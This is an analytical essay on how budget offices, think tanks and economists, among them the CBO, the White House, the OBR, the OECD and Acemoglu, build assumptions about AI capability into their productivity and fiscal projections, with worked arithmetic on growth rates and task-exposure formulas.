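# How official assessments of AI's economic and social effects treat rapidly improving capabilities

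## What an assessment of AI's effects has to assume

Governments, central banks, international organisations and think tanks publish estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth, employment, prices, public finances and security. Finance ministries use these estimates to judge how much a country can afford to borrow, central banks to set interest rates, and labour ministries to decide which kinds of training to fund. Many of the projections cover ten years and some cover thirty. AI may change a great deal in that time, so each estimate depends on an assumption about how capable AI will become. Some authors state the assumption, while others leave readers to infer it from the data behind the estimate. Some documents do not contain enough information for readers to infer it.

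### From capability to effects

Every estimate assumes a link from capability to adoption and from adoption to effects. Capability means what an AI system can do when used well, even if nobody yet uses it that way. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, means how widely and deeply people and organisations use AI. Effects are the resulting changes in output, jobs, prices and budgets.

If a developer releases a model that can settle routine insurance claims as accurately as an experienced clerk, only AI capability changes that day. Insurers then have to connect the model to their records, satisfy their regulator and reorganise the clerks' work, which may take years. The cost of handling a claim falls only after that. An insurer may then cut its premiums, keep the saving as profit, employ fewer clerks, or sell more policies with the same number. Public revenue depends on which of these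 happens, because governments tax wages, profits and purchases at different rates.

Assessments start at different points in this chain. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, starts its overview with adoption and traces how it affects growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, and then federal revenues and spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, starts earlier, with AI's capabilities. It projects that the effects on work will depend on how broad those capabilities become, how quickly they improve and how fast organisations adopt them. It traces many disagreements among economists to whether they think general-purpose AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. Two economists who agree about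 how labour markets work can still reach opposite conclusions because they expect AI to have different capabilities.

Researchers measure AI capability with tests, but a test score does not convert into a quantity of work. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, expressed as the hours a skilled person would need. METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks come mostly from software and related fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The people used for comparison are also closer to new hires than to staff who know the project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and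 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that scored highest on its own capabilities index.

Evidence about AI's effects outside the tests is even scarcer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, found no models with validated parameters for predicting changes in society from technical capability. It describes even the first step, from AI's skill at coding to a software developer's productivity, as difficult. Anyone who estimates national output from an assumption about AI's capability therefore has to rely partly on judgement.

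### Moving one link and freezing another

A projection can hold each of its inputs fixed or let it change. Suppose an economist estimates the gain in output by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI can take on, the saving on that work, labour's share of costs, and the share of firms that use AI. With invented figures of 20 percent, 30 percent, 60 percent and 50 percent, the gain is 1.8 percent. If every firm adopts AI over the next decade and the other inputs stay fixed, the gain doubles to 3.6 percent and can go no higher, even if AI improves in the meantime. If better models also double the saving on each task, the gain reaches 7.2 percent. If they double the range of work as well, it reaches 14.4 percent, eight times the original estimate from the same formula.

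Published studies differ in this way. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) stops at the first link. It measures exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could do or speed up, by calculating the share of occupational skills for which AI has demonstrated capability in at least one setting. It makes no assumption about adoption, so it cannot be used to predict how many jobs will change or when. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) assumes that capability grows. It uses experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to estimate how much more productive people become as models improve, projects that improvement ten years ahead, and puts it into a multiplication much like the one above. It holds the economy's task structure fixed, so AI gets steadily better at an unchanging set of tasks, and it leaves out how wages, prices and demand would respond.

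An assessment that holds AI capabilities fixed leaves out more the faster they improve, and lately they have improved fast. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, whose top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering came out. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 on the index, and its GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The first 24-point rise took 29 months and the second took 15. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

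### Three kinds of assessment

A fixed-capability assessment estimates the effects of AI as it stood at a given date and lets only adoption grow. This assumption may be implicit. For example, a projection to 2035 based on ratings of what 2023 models could do assumes that AI will be more widely used by 2035 but no more capable. An explicit-trajectory assessment states one or more paths for future capabilities and bases its analysis on them. It might assume, for instance, that by 2030 AI can finish a month-long software project without supervision but still cannot do most manual work. An unstated-capability assessment varies growth, job losses or adoption directly, without describing what AI could do in each case. A finance ministry does this when it runs its debt model with productivity growth half a point higher, then half a point lower, and labels the results "high AI impact" and "low AI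 impact".

Readers can tell which path of AI capability an assessment assumes by asking what AI can do in the final year of the projection and where the authors state this. The final year is the most useful because the paths have had the most time to separate by then, whereas nearly all of them look alike in the first year. Asking where the authors state the answer keeps readers from filling in their own. Sometimes the answer is in a technical appendix, in the date of a data set. Readers will have to ask more than once for many documents, because the central projection may assume one kind of path and a box of scenarios another.

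There are decent reasons to hold capability fixed. Doing so lets an assessment use data on current systems instead of guesses about future ones. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, much of what happens in the next ten years may also come from systems that already exist. It is reasonable to ask what today's AI would do if everyone used it, but the answer is not a forecast, because it omits the effects of later improvements.

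Authors who set out a trajectory for AI capabilities risk being visibly wrong about the technology, and they still have to get from capability to output through the weak links described above. But readers who disagree with them can see what they disagree with.

An assessment can also be useful without stating how capable AI will be. A treasury can examine whether it could carry its debt under slower growth without assuming anything about AI's capabilities. But the same amount of growth can come from AI that assists workers or from AI that replaces them, and the consequences for wages and tax revenue are quite different. Readers also cannot tell which of the assessment's cases the world has moved towards when a much better model comes out.

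### Baselines, scenarios and forecasts

A baseline is the central projection against which an official body measures policies and risks. CBO's budget baseline assumes that current tax and spending laws generally remain in place, and Congress uses it as a benchmark for proposed legislation. *The Better Budget Process Initiative*, a set of reform papers from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, quotes CBO as saying that its baseline is "not intended to provide a forecast of future outcomes".

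That disclaimer covers only legislation. In an older note on its economic assumptions, CBO described the economic side of the baseline as its best estimate of the economy's path over ten years if the law stays the same. It called the first two years a forecast and the other eight a projection. The baseline assumes constant law but not constant technology, so the best estimate has to include any effect of AI on productivity. Forecasters who leave out better AI are still making a prediction about it, even if unintentionally.

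A forecast is a statement of what its authors expect, ideally with a probability, and anyone can later check whether it was right. A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually without a probability. Its authors were not wrong if it doesn't happen, and critics can only fault them for describing something implausible or leaving out the case that mattered. Readers still tend to mistake the middle of several scenarios for a forecast.

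An assessment can combine unconditional predictions with predictions that assume a given level of AI capability. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of prediction about the US economy from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The conditional predictions assume a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks, but respondents must still judge how widely AI will be adopted and what effects it will have. Comparing the two sets shows how much the predictions depend on the assumption about capability, which a single central projection cannot show.

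### Productivity and the arithmetic of growth

Most of these estimates reach the economy through productivity, and official statisticians keep two measures of it. Labour productivity, in the definition of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not account for. BLS obtains its growth by subtraction, as the portion of output growth that remains unexplained after the growth of inputs. A standard formula connects the two measures:

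growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of income and firms install 3 percent more equipment per hour worked, output per hour rises by 1 percent even if total factor productivity does not change. AI can raise output per hour both by adding capital and by raising total factor productivity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates the output that comes from additional capital from the output that comes from better decisions, innovation and fuller use of existing resources. A boom in data centres could therefore raise labour productivity well before AI makes anyone's work more efficient. BLS points out that total factor productivity reflects not only technology but also inputs that are hard to count, such as workers' education and experience.

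The estimated size of AI's effect depends on whether an assessment measures total factor productivity or output. Higher total factor productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital, which raises output further. In the standard growth model, with capital's share of income at a third, a 1 percent rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output by about 1.5 percent.

People also often confuse a percentage point of annual growth with a percentage change in the level of output. When an economy's growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year, its growth rate is one percentage point higher, and the effect on output compounds. The table starts from output of 100 and growth of 2 percent a year without AI.

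| Annual growth | Output after ten years | Gain over the 2 percent path |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 percent | 121.9 | none |
| 2.1 percent | 123.1 | 1.0 percent |
| 3.0 percent | 134.4 | 10.2 percent |
| 5.0 percent | 162.9 | 33.6 percent |

An extra 0.1 percentage point of annual growth for ten years adds about 1 percent to output, and an extra 1 point adds about 10 percent. "AI will add 1 percent" could therefore mean a total gain of 1 percent over the decade or a gain about ten times as large, from an extra point of growth each year. Taking the tenth root converts a ten-year change in level to an annual rate. For example, a level 10 percent higher after ten years is equivalent to 0.96 percent a year, because 1.10 to the power of one tenth is 1.0096. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses conversions of this sort to compare estimates of a ten-year rise in output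 with predictions of annual growth.

A ten-year average does not show when AI's effects on growth occur, and for AI the timing may matter most. If AI adds nothing to annual growth for seven years and then adds 1 percentage point a year once much more capable systems are in use, output after ten years is 3 percent above its old path. A steady 0.3 points a year from the start produces the same 3 percent, so a table of ten-year averages would show identical figures for both cases. If growth then continues at the same rate in each case, output in the twentieth year is about 14 percent above its old path in the first case and about 6 percent in the second.

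## Budget baselines in the United States and the United Kingdom

A budget baseline needs a productivity forecast because tax revenue grows with output. Official forecasters in the United States and the United Kingdom now expect AI to add a fraction of a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

### The Congressional Budget Office

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (2026) included AI in its baseline for the first time. It projects that productivity will grow faster in the later years of the period to 2036 "as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted". AI adds about 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. The office's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that total output will grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and by 1.8 percent a year after that.

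In this account, AI adoption grows. A month earlier, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) had used the same terms in a shorter forecast, where the adoption of generative AI supports growth in 2027 and 2028. Neither that forecast nor the summary of the February outlook describes any improvement in the systems themselves. The only change described by 2036 is that more people use AI, which makes the baseline a fixed-capability assessment in practice. The office closed its economic forecast on 3 December 2025, so the forecast reflects, at best, the AI available on that date. The adoption figure may implicitly include some improvement, since firms may adopt AI faster as models get better, but readers cannot separate that effect from the rest of the figure.

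The Congressional Budget Office published a report on AI in December 2024, but its January 2025 baseline included no separate AI effect. In July 2025, it gave a presentation showing how total factor productivity growth affects federal debt (Congressional Budget Office, 2025), an analysis that doesn't require a view about AI.

The Congressional Budget Office's projected growth rate hardly changed when it added AI to its baseline. The January 2025 baseline had output growing by 1.8 percent a year from 2029 to 2034 and by 1.7 percent in 2035, nearly the same as the new one. The office explains that some changes since then raise economic activity and others lower it. In the later years, AI raises growth while an ageing population limits the supply of workers. A legislator who looked only at the growth rate would not know that the baseline now includes AI. The office's *The Economic Outlook for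 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) does not mention AI.

Those slides show potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, growing by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. The office attributes the slowdown to weaker productivity growth in the second half of the projection, when better AI would have had the most time to arrive and spread. AI's contribution may still rise in those years, but not by enough to offset whatever else is slowing productivity growth.

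### The White House forecast

For its 2027 budget, the White House (2026) projects average growth of 3.0 percent a year from 2026 to 2036. It compares this with forecasts of about 1.8 percent from the Congressional Budget Office and the median Federal Reserve policymaker, and about 1.9 percent from a panel of private forecasters. Part of the gap arises because the White House assumes that the president's proposals take effect, while the Congressional Budget Office bases its forecast on current law.

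The Council of Economic Advisers, the group of economists who advise the president, breaks the 3 percent into the growth rates of six components in *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026). These rates add up to the growth of output, apart from rounding.

| Component (percentage points a year) | 1953–2019 | 2019 to mid-2025 | Mid-2025 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
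| Share of people in the labour force | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Share of the labour force in work | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weekly hours | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Output per hour, private non-farm business | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Adjustment to the whole economy | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Growth of output | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The forecast depends on the fifth row. Output speeds up even though population growth falls by almost half, because output per hour grows a full point faster than it has since 2019. The council notes that the country last sustained such a pace between 1948 and 1963. It attributes the faster growth to AI, deregulation and tax policy but gives no separate figure for any of them. About AI, it says only that "increasing use" should raise productivity growth. This is an unstated-capability assessment, and readers cannot tell how much of the acceleration the council expects from AI. If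 AI contributes no more than the Congressional Budget Office expects, deregulation and tax cuts have to supply nearly all of the acceleration. If AI supplies most of it, the administration is assuming an AI effect several times as large as the budget office's.

Projected growth falls from 3.5 percent in 2026 to 3.1 percent for the next three years and 2.9 percent from 2031 onwards. The faster early growth fits tax changes and the rebound from a government shutdown, which the council also cites. Steadily improving AI would more plausibly make growth speed up over time.

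The White House estimates that if growth were one percentage point lower every year and unemployment were unchanged, deficits between 2026 and 2036 would be about $4.3 trillion higher in total. At the same ratio, the 1.2-point gap between the two baselines corresponds to a difference in deficits of about $5 trillion, and an AI effect of 0.1 point to about $0.4 trillion.

### What the president's economists wrote about AI

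The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) reports that the computing power used to train a model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It also reports that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every seven months for six years, and that scores on a well-known coding test rose from 4 to 72 percent between 2023 and 2024. The council concludes that future AI will probably be very different from today's.

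None of this enters the paper's economic analysis. The council considers only "narrow" AI, which cannot do everything a person can, and leaves artificial general intelligence, which could do all human intellectual tasks, for further study. It does so because in a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, machines that can do every human task raise growth to 45 percent a year, which would make output about 41 times as large after ten years. Setting aside such an extreme result is understandable, but the choice also leaves out everything between today's systems and Hanson's. An AI that could do nine-tenths of all intellectual tasks would still be narrow by the council's definition, though its economic effects could be very different from those of the AI the council was measuring.

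The council lists outside estimates that range from a gain of about 1 percent in the level of output to 45 percent or more. The highest, Hanson's, is a growth rate, while the others are changes in level, mostly over ten years, so the range understates the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Nearly all of the estimates also assume that AI can only partly replace human labour.

The council seems wrong to suggest that the lowest estimates are ruled out by AI-related investment having raised output at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. Over half a year, that rate raises output by about 0.65 percent, which is less than even the lowest estimate listed, 0.9 percent. More importantly, the low estimates concern the lasting gain from using AI, so a boom in building data centres cannot refute them.

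The Council of Economic Advisers turned the paper into a chapter of its annual report in April. The chapter, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is again limited to "empirical data that can be measured today". The same report contains the growth forecast to 2036, which relies on AI having effects that nobody can measure yet.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

In Britain, the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts that governments must use to plan their budgets. It is more open than either American forecaster about the size and timing of AI's effect. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), published with the November budget, AI's contribution to annual productivity growth builds "as adoption grows" and reaches 0.2 percentage points by the fifth year. Here too, adoption changes over the forecast period, but the OBR gives no path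 for AI's capabilities.

The OBR expects productivity to grow by 1.0 percent that year, with AI contributing 0.2 percentage points, or a fifth of the growth. In the same outlook, it cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent. Its reasons included weak recent data, less trade and an ageing population that needs more care workers. It also judged that AI would raise productivity less over five years than computers and the internet did before 2008.

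According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) said that AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage point to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that decade. In its November outlook, the OBR said only that the effect after the fifth year could be larger, and referred readers to an annex of its *Forecasting productivity* (2025). The OBR's long-term report of July 2026, *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), attributes the 0.8 point to "more optimistic estimates" and also cites estimates of under 0.2 point. The 0.8 point is therefore the top of a range, and four times the office's central figure for the fifth year. The second half of the decade begins about when the five-year forecast ends, so most of even the optimistic effect would fall outside the numbers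 used to judge a chancellor's budget.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does show how faster productivity growth would affect that judgement. The government's main fiscal rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029-30, and the central forecast meets it with £22 billion to spare. In the upside case, productivity growth reaches 1.5 percent and the surplus is £59 billion. In the downside case, growth stays at 0.5 percent and the result is a £6 billion deficit. The upside case combines a larger boost from AI with a fuller recovery from the pandemic and the energy crisis, and the OBR doesn't separate the two, so readers can't tell how much of the extra £37 billion depends on better AI.

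The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in March, keeps the November forecast for total factor productivity. It forecasts slightly higher overall productivity growth than in November because of investment.

The July report has to look 50 years ahead, which makes an assumption about AI harder to avoid. The Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that growth in total factor productivity will rise from 0.8 to 1 percent over the ten years after the medium-term forecast ends, as the damage from Brexit fades and the effect of AI grows. Even if AI supplied the whole of that increase, its contribution around 2040 would be about 0.4 point, half of the optimistic estimate. Growth in total factor productivity then stays at 1 percent until 2076. The report doesn't describe what AI will be able to do by then, and perhaps it couldn't sensibly try, but holding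 the rate constant for 35 years implies that AI will be an ordinary source of progress, like those before it.

The OBR also bases its alternative scenarios on history. In the higher-productivity scenario, total factor productivity grows by about 1.3 percent a year, as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis. In the lower one, it grows by 0.2 percent a year, the rate since 2009. Output in 2075-76 is almost 17 percent above the baseline in the higher scenario and about 35 percent below it in the lower one. Including the extra investment that faster progress brings, productivity in the higher scenario, the report's most optimistic, grows by about 1.8 percent a year, which is still below Britain's average of around 2.5 percent between 1975 and 2007. Past eras are a reasonable guide to ordinary variation, but a range drawn from them cannot include the possibility of machines that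 could do most office work, because no past era had them. In a separate box, the OBR does consider how tax receipts might change if AI replaces workers.

### Why forecasters publish the middle

The Congressional Budget Office builds its projections to "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law". The Office for Budget Responsibility likewise places its central forecast in the middle of a wide range. "The middle" could mean the median, with half the probability on each side, or the mean, the probability-weighted average. These are equal when the possible outcomes are spread evenly on both sides, but AI may spread them unevenly, with a modest effect most likely and a small chance of a very large one.

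Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to growth of 1.8 percent a year and a 20 percent chance to growth of 5 percent. The median is 1.8 percent. The mean is

0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.44 percent.

After ten years, output starting from 100 would reach 119.5 in the slow case and 162.9 in the fast one, with an expected level of 128.2. A baseline built on the median would put it at 119.5. If the chance of fast growth rises from 20 to 40 percent, mean growth rises to 3.1 percent, but median growth stays at 1.8 percent until fast growth becomes more likely than not, when it jumps to 5 percent. A budget office could therefore become much more worried or hopeful about AI for years without changing its central figure.

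There are good reasons to publish the median anyway. The mean in this example, 2.4 percent growth, occurs in neither case, so a government that planned for it would be wrong either way. The mean also depends heavily on the probability of the fast case, which nobody knows how to estimate well. Each extra ten percentage points of probability adds about 0.3 percentage points to mean growth. By the White House's rule of thumb, that would be worth more than a trillion dollars over eleven years, so every minister with an unfunded programme would have a reason to argue for a higher probability. A median is harder to manipulate in this way. Legislators also need to compare bills against the same baseline, and a figure that shifted with every new AI model would serve that purpose poorly.

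The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* acknowledges, in a box on past forecasts, that successive forecasts were "too optimistic". Over ten years the office lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2 percent to 1.25 percent, and it has since lowered it to 1.0 percent. Each of those forecasts included revenue that did not materialise. In March the office observed that British governments had repeatedly planned to cut borrowing and then postponed it, partly because growth was weaker than expected. If AI raises growth above the baseline, a government receives unexpected revenue, but if it has already spent gains that fail to appear, it has to borrow more or make cuts later. The July report found that late action costs much more than early action.

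Forecasters usually publish a range around a central forecast to show the uncertainty it hides. The OBR bases its range for near-term growth on the size of its past errors, which gives about a one-in-five chance that growth in 2026 exceeds 3 percent. The Congressional Budget Office gives a two-thirds chance that output in current prices will grow by an average of between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2 percent, the top of that range corresponds to real growth of about 3 percent, roughly the administration's forecast. Real growth of 5 percent is well above the range, in the remaining third of the probability, which covers all outcomes above or below it. Neither office's range shows how much of the uncertainty comes from AI.

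Douglas Elmendorf, who directed the Congressional Budget Office from 2009 to 2015, thinks the office should project a larger boost from AI. That view is compatible with projecting the median outcome. If ordinary improvement in AI over ten years would add, say, 0.3 or 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, then the office's median is too low, and it could correct this by assuming that the models of 2036 will be better than those of 2025. But no defensible median would reflect a small chance of explosive growth, so a budget office that took that chance seriously would have to publish a second projection with a probability attached.

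## Productivity estimates built from lists of tasks

Official and academic estimates of AI's effect on productivity often start from a list of the tasks that workers do. An economist counts the tasks that AI could help with, estimates how many of them firms will find worth handing over within ten years, and multiplies by the average saving:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

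The multiplication applies Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. When an activity becomes cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by the percentage cost saving times the activity's share of output. If payroll work makes up 1 percent of output and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent. The theorem holds exactly only for small changes, so it is less suited to the AI that some forecasters expect by 2033 than to the AI of 2023.

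### How researchers score exposure

The exposed share usually comes from one set of ratings. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) assessed whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks without lowering quality. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database and covered 1,016 occupations. A task counts as directly exposed if the model could do this alone, and goes into a separate class if the model would need extra software built around it. The researchers and experienced reviewers of OpenAI's models rated the work by hand, and an early version of GPT-4 also rated it.

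The share of tasks counted as exposed depends heavily on how much weight the extra-software class gets. In GPT-4's ratings, the share is 14 percent if that class gets no weight, 35 percent if it gets half weight and 56 percent if it gets full weight. In the human ratings, the shares are 15, 31 and 47 percent.

Eloundou and colleagues say that they measure what is "technically feasible now" and don't predict when AI will develop further or when firms will adopt it. The extra-software class looks ahead a little, since much of that software did not exist yet, but it still assumes a model from early 2023. Later users of the ratings have been less careful about the date. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found policy studies from 2024 to 2026 that used the ratings to identify which workers need help, although the answer depends on what AI can do when the help arrives.

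### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used these ratings in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He estimates that 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI.

He takes his figure for the share worth automating, 23 percent, from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They estimated how often computer vision, AI that interprets images, would cost less than the workers who now do the same visual tasks. The figure may be a poor guide to language models, because a vision system often needs its own cameras and training data, while a firm can try a language model for the price of a subscription.

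For the saving, Acemoglu averages two experiments. In one, customer-service agents with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive, and in the other, professionals using ChatGPT wrote 40 percent faster. The average is 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for about 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

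Total factor productivity therefore rises by 0.66 percent over the decade, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes a figure of 0.71 percent from the first draft. The formula gives that result with a labour share of 57 percent. Output rises more than productivity because firms invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for the increase in output as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

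This is a fixed-capability assessment. The ratings describe the models of early 2023, and the experiments tested models of about the same age. The ten-year horizon affects the estimate only through the 23 percent figure, as time for firms to adopt uses of AI that are already profitable.

### The same ratings, read differently

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that projects the effects of US policy, uses the same formula and ratings but finds twice as much exposure. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, attributes the difference to a second scale from Eloundou and colleagues, which places each task in one of five bands by how much of it AI could complete.

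| Share of the task AI could complete | Score from Eloundou and colleagues | Weight in Acemoglu's estimate | Weight in Arnon's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50 percent | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 90 percent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90 to 99 percent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Acemoglu and Arnon both count a task only if AI could do more than half of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read a score of 0.5 as "half the task" and so left out all tasks with that score, although AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of each. Arnon includes them and gets 40 percent. Using the scores directly as weights gives 38 percent, which suggests that including these tasks matters much more than their exact weights. If Arnon is right about what the score means, correcting this would raise Acemoglu's result from 0.66 to 1.3 percent without any improvement in AI.

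Arnon keeps the 23 percent figure, so AI affects a little over 9 percent of output at first. He assumes this share rises to about 15 percent over two decades, partly because the industries that use AI most grow faster than others and partly because automation becomes profitable in more cases. He also assumes the average saving on labour rises from 25 to 40 percent "over the coming decades" as the technology improves. He fits the adoption curve to personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which reached 40 to 50 percent of workers within about ten years.

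In this projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The effect peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades to less than 0.04 points a year. AI raises the level of productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that this would cut US deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

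Unlike Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that AI improves. In a rough calculation with Acemoglu's labour share and full adoption, Arnon's starting inputs give a gain of about 1.2 percent. Raising only the labour saving to 40 percent gives 2.0 percent, and raising the affected share to 15 percent as well gives 3.2 percent. Arnon projects how the labour saving grows but does not specify what a model could do in 2035 that it could not do in 2025. The projection is also cautious, because the average task takes decades to reach about the level that writing had reached in 2023. Arnon's own list of experiments includes a 40 percent gain in speed for basic writing with an early ChatGPT and a 56 percent gain for a programming exercise.

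AI's projected contribution rises and then fades under the assumption that AI is one technology that firms gradually finish adopting. If models keep becoming capable of new kinds of work, firms will keep finding new uses to adopt, and there is no particular reason for the contribution to fade in the 2030s.

### The OECD's expanded capabilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly rich member countries, has adapted Acemoglu's framework twice. One of the resulting papers, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), combines measured gains in individual tasks with exposure and with projected adoption rates, which replace Acemoglu's 23 percent. It then adds up the effects across industries that buy from one another. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth and 0.4 to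 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The range for total factor productivity is about four to nine times Acemoglu's annual rate.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief's OECD slides on *Miracle or Myth?* (2025) also consider whether there would be enough demand for what AI makes cheaper. If banks can serve twice as many customers with the same staff but the public does not want twice as much banking, workers move to industries where AI helps less, and the average gain falls. In Arnon's model, the industries most exposed to AI take up a larger share of the economy over time, which raises the average gain. Neither possibility depends on how good AI gets, but the choice between them matters more as AI improves, because larger savings in some industries cause more workers and spending to move between industries.

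A year later, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended their work to the G7 group of large advanced economies. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. In several others, the gains are up to 50% smaller because finance and information technology make up less of the economy and firms adopt AI more slowly. A newer abstract of the 2024 paper, quoted in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), also gives a higher estimate than before, putting the effect on total factor productivity at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

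Some of the OECD's scenarios assume "expanded AI capabilities", which slides from the OECD's *KI Forum* combine with medium adoption in one case and high adoption in another. These scenarios raise the exposed share in a single step, so that AI can help with more of the existing list of tasks. The 2023 ratings make such a step easy, because counting the extra-software class in full instead of at half weight raises GPT-4's exposed share from 35 to 56 percent.

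The OECD paper's optimistic case raises the share of tasks exposed to AI in a single step. This is more useful than holding the share fixed, because it separates gains in what AI can do from growth in how many people use it. But the higher share has no date, so it doesn't show how quickly capabilities improve. It also can't exceed what raters in 2023 thought a language model with good software might manage, and much of that software has since arrived. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rated the tasks again, taking as its ordinary, off-the-shelf system one that plans, browses the web and works in office programs. The OECD paper's optimistic case for a decade may describe a good part of what happened in two years.

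### Which inputs better AI would move

Progress in AI can raise different inputs to the formula. A model that can do a new kind of work, such as reading engineering drawings, raises exposure. A model that is cheaper or needs less setup raises the share of tasks worth automating. A model that works faster or makes fewer mistakes that someone has to fix raises the saving. The table shows Acemoglu's estimate with some of these inputs doubled.

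| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9 percent | 23 percent | 14.4 percent | 0.66 percent |
| Exposure doubled | 39.8 percent | 23 percent | 14.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Share worth automating doubled | 19.9 percent | 46 percent | 14.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Both doubled | 39.8 percent | 46 percent | 14.4 percent | 2.6 percent |
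| Saving doubled as well | 39.8 percent | 46 percent | 28.8 percent | 5.3 percent |

If exposure and the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate both double, AI adds about 0.26 percentage points a year, which is more than Arnon's peak and close to the bottom of the OECD's range. Both doublings are plausible, since Arnon gets the higher exposure from the 2023 ratings alone, and doubling the profitable share would still leave more than half of the exposed tasks to people. A single advance could also change all the inputs at once. If a model becomes so reliable that nobody has to check the invoices it processes, the task takes less labour, automation becomes profitable for smaller firms, and related tasks that were too risky before become possible.

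Each input has a limit, however. AI cannot save more than 100 percent of the labour in a task, so with Acemoglu's figures for exposure and labour share, the formula cannot give a productivity gain of more than about 10.6 percent.

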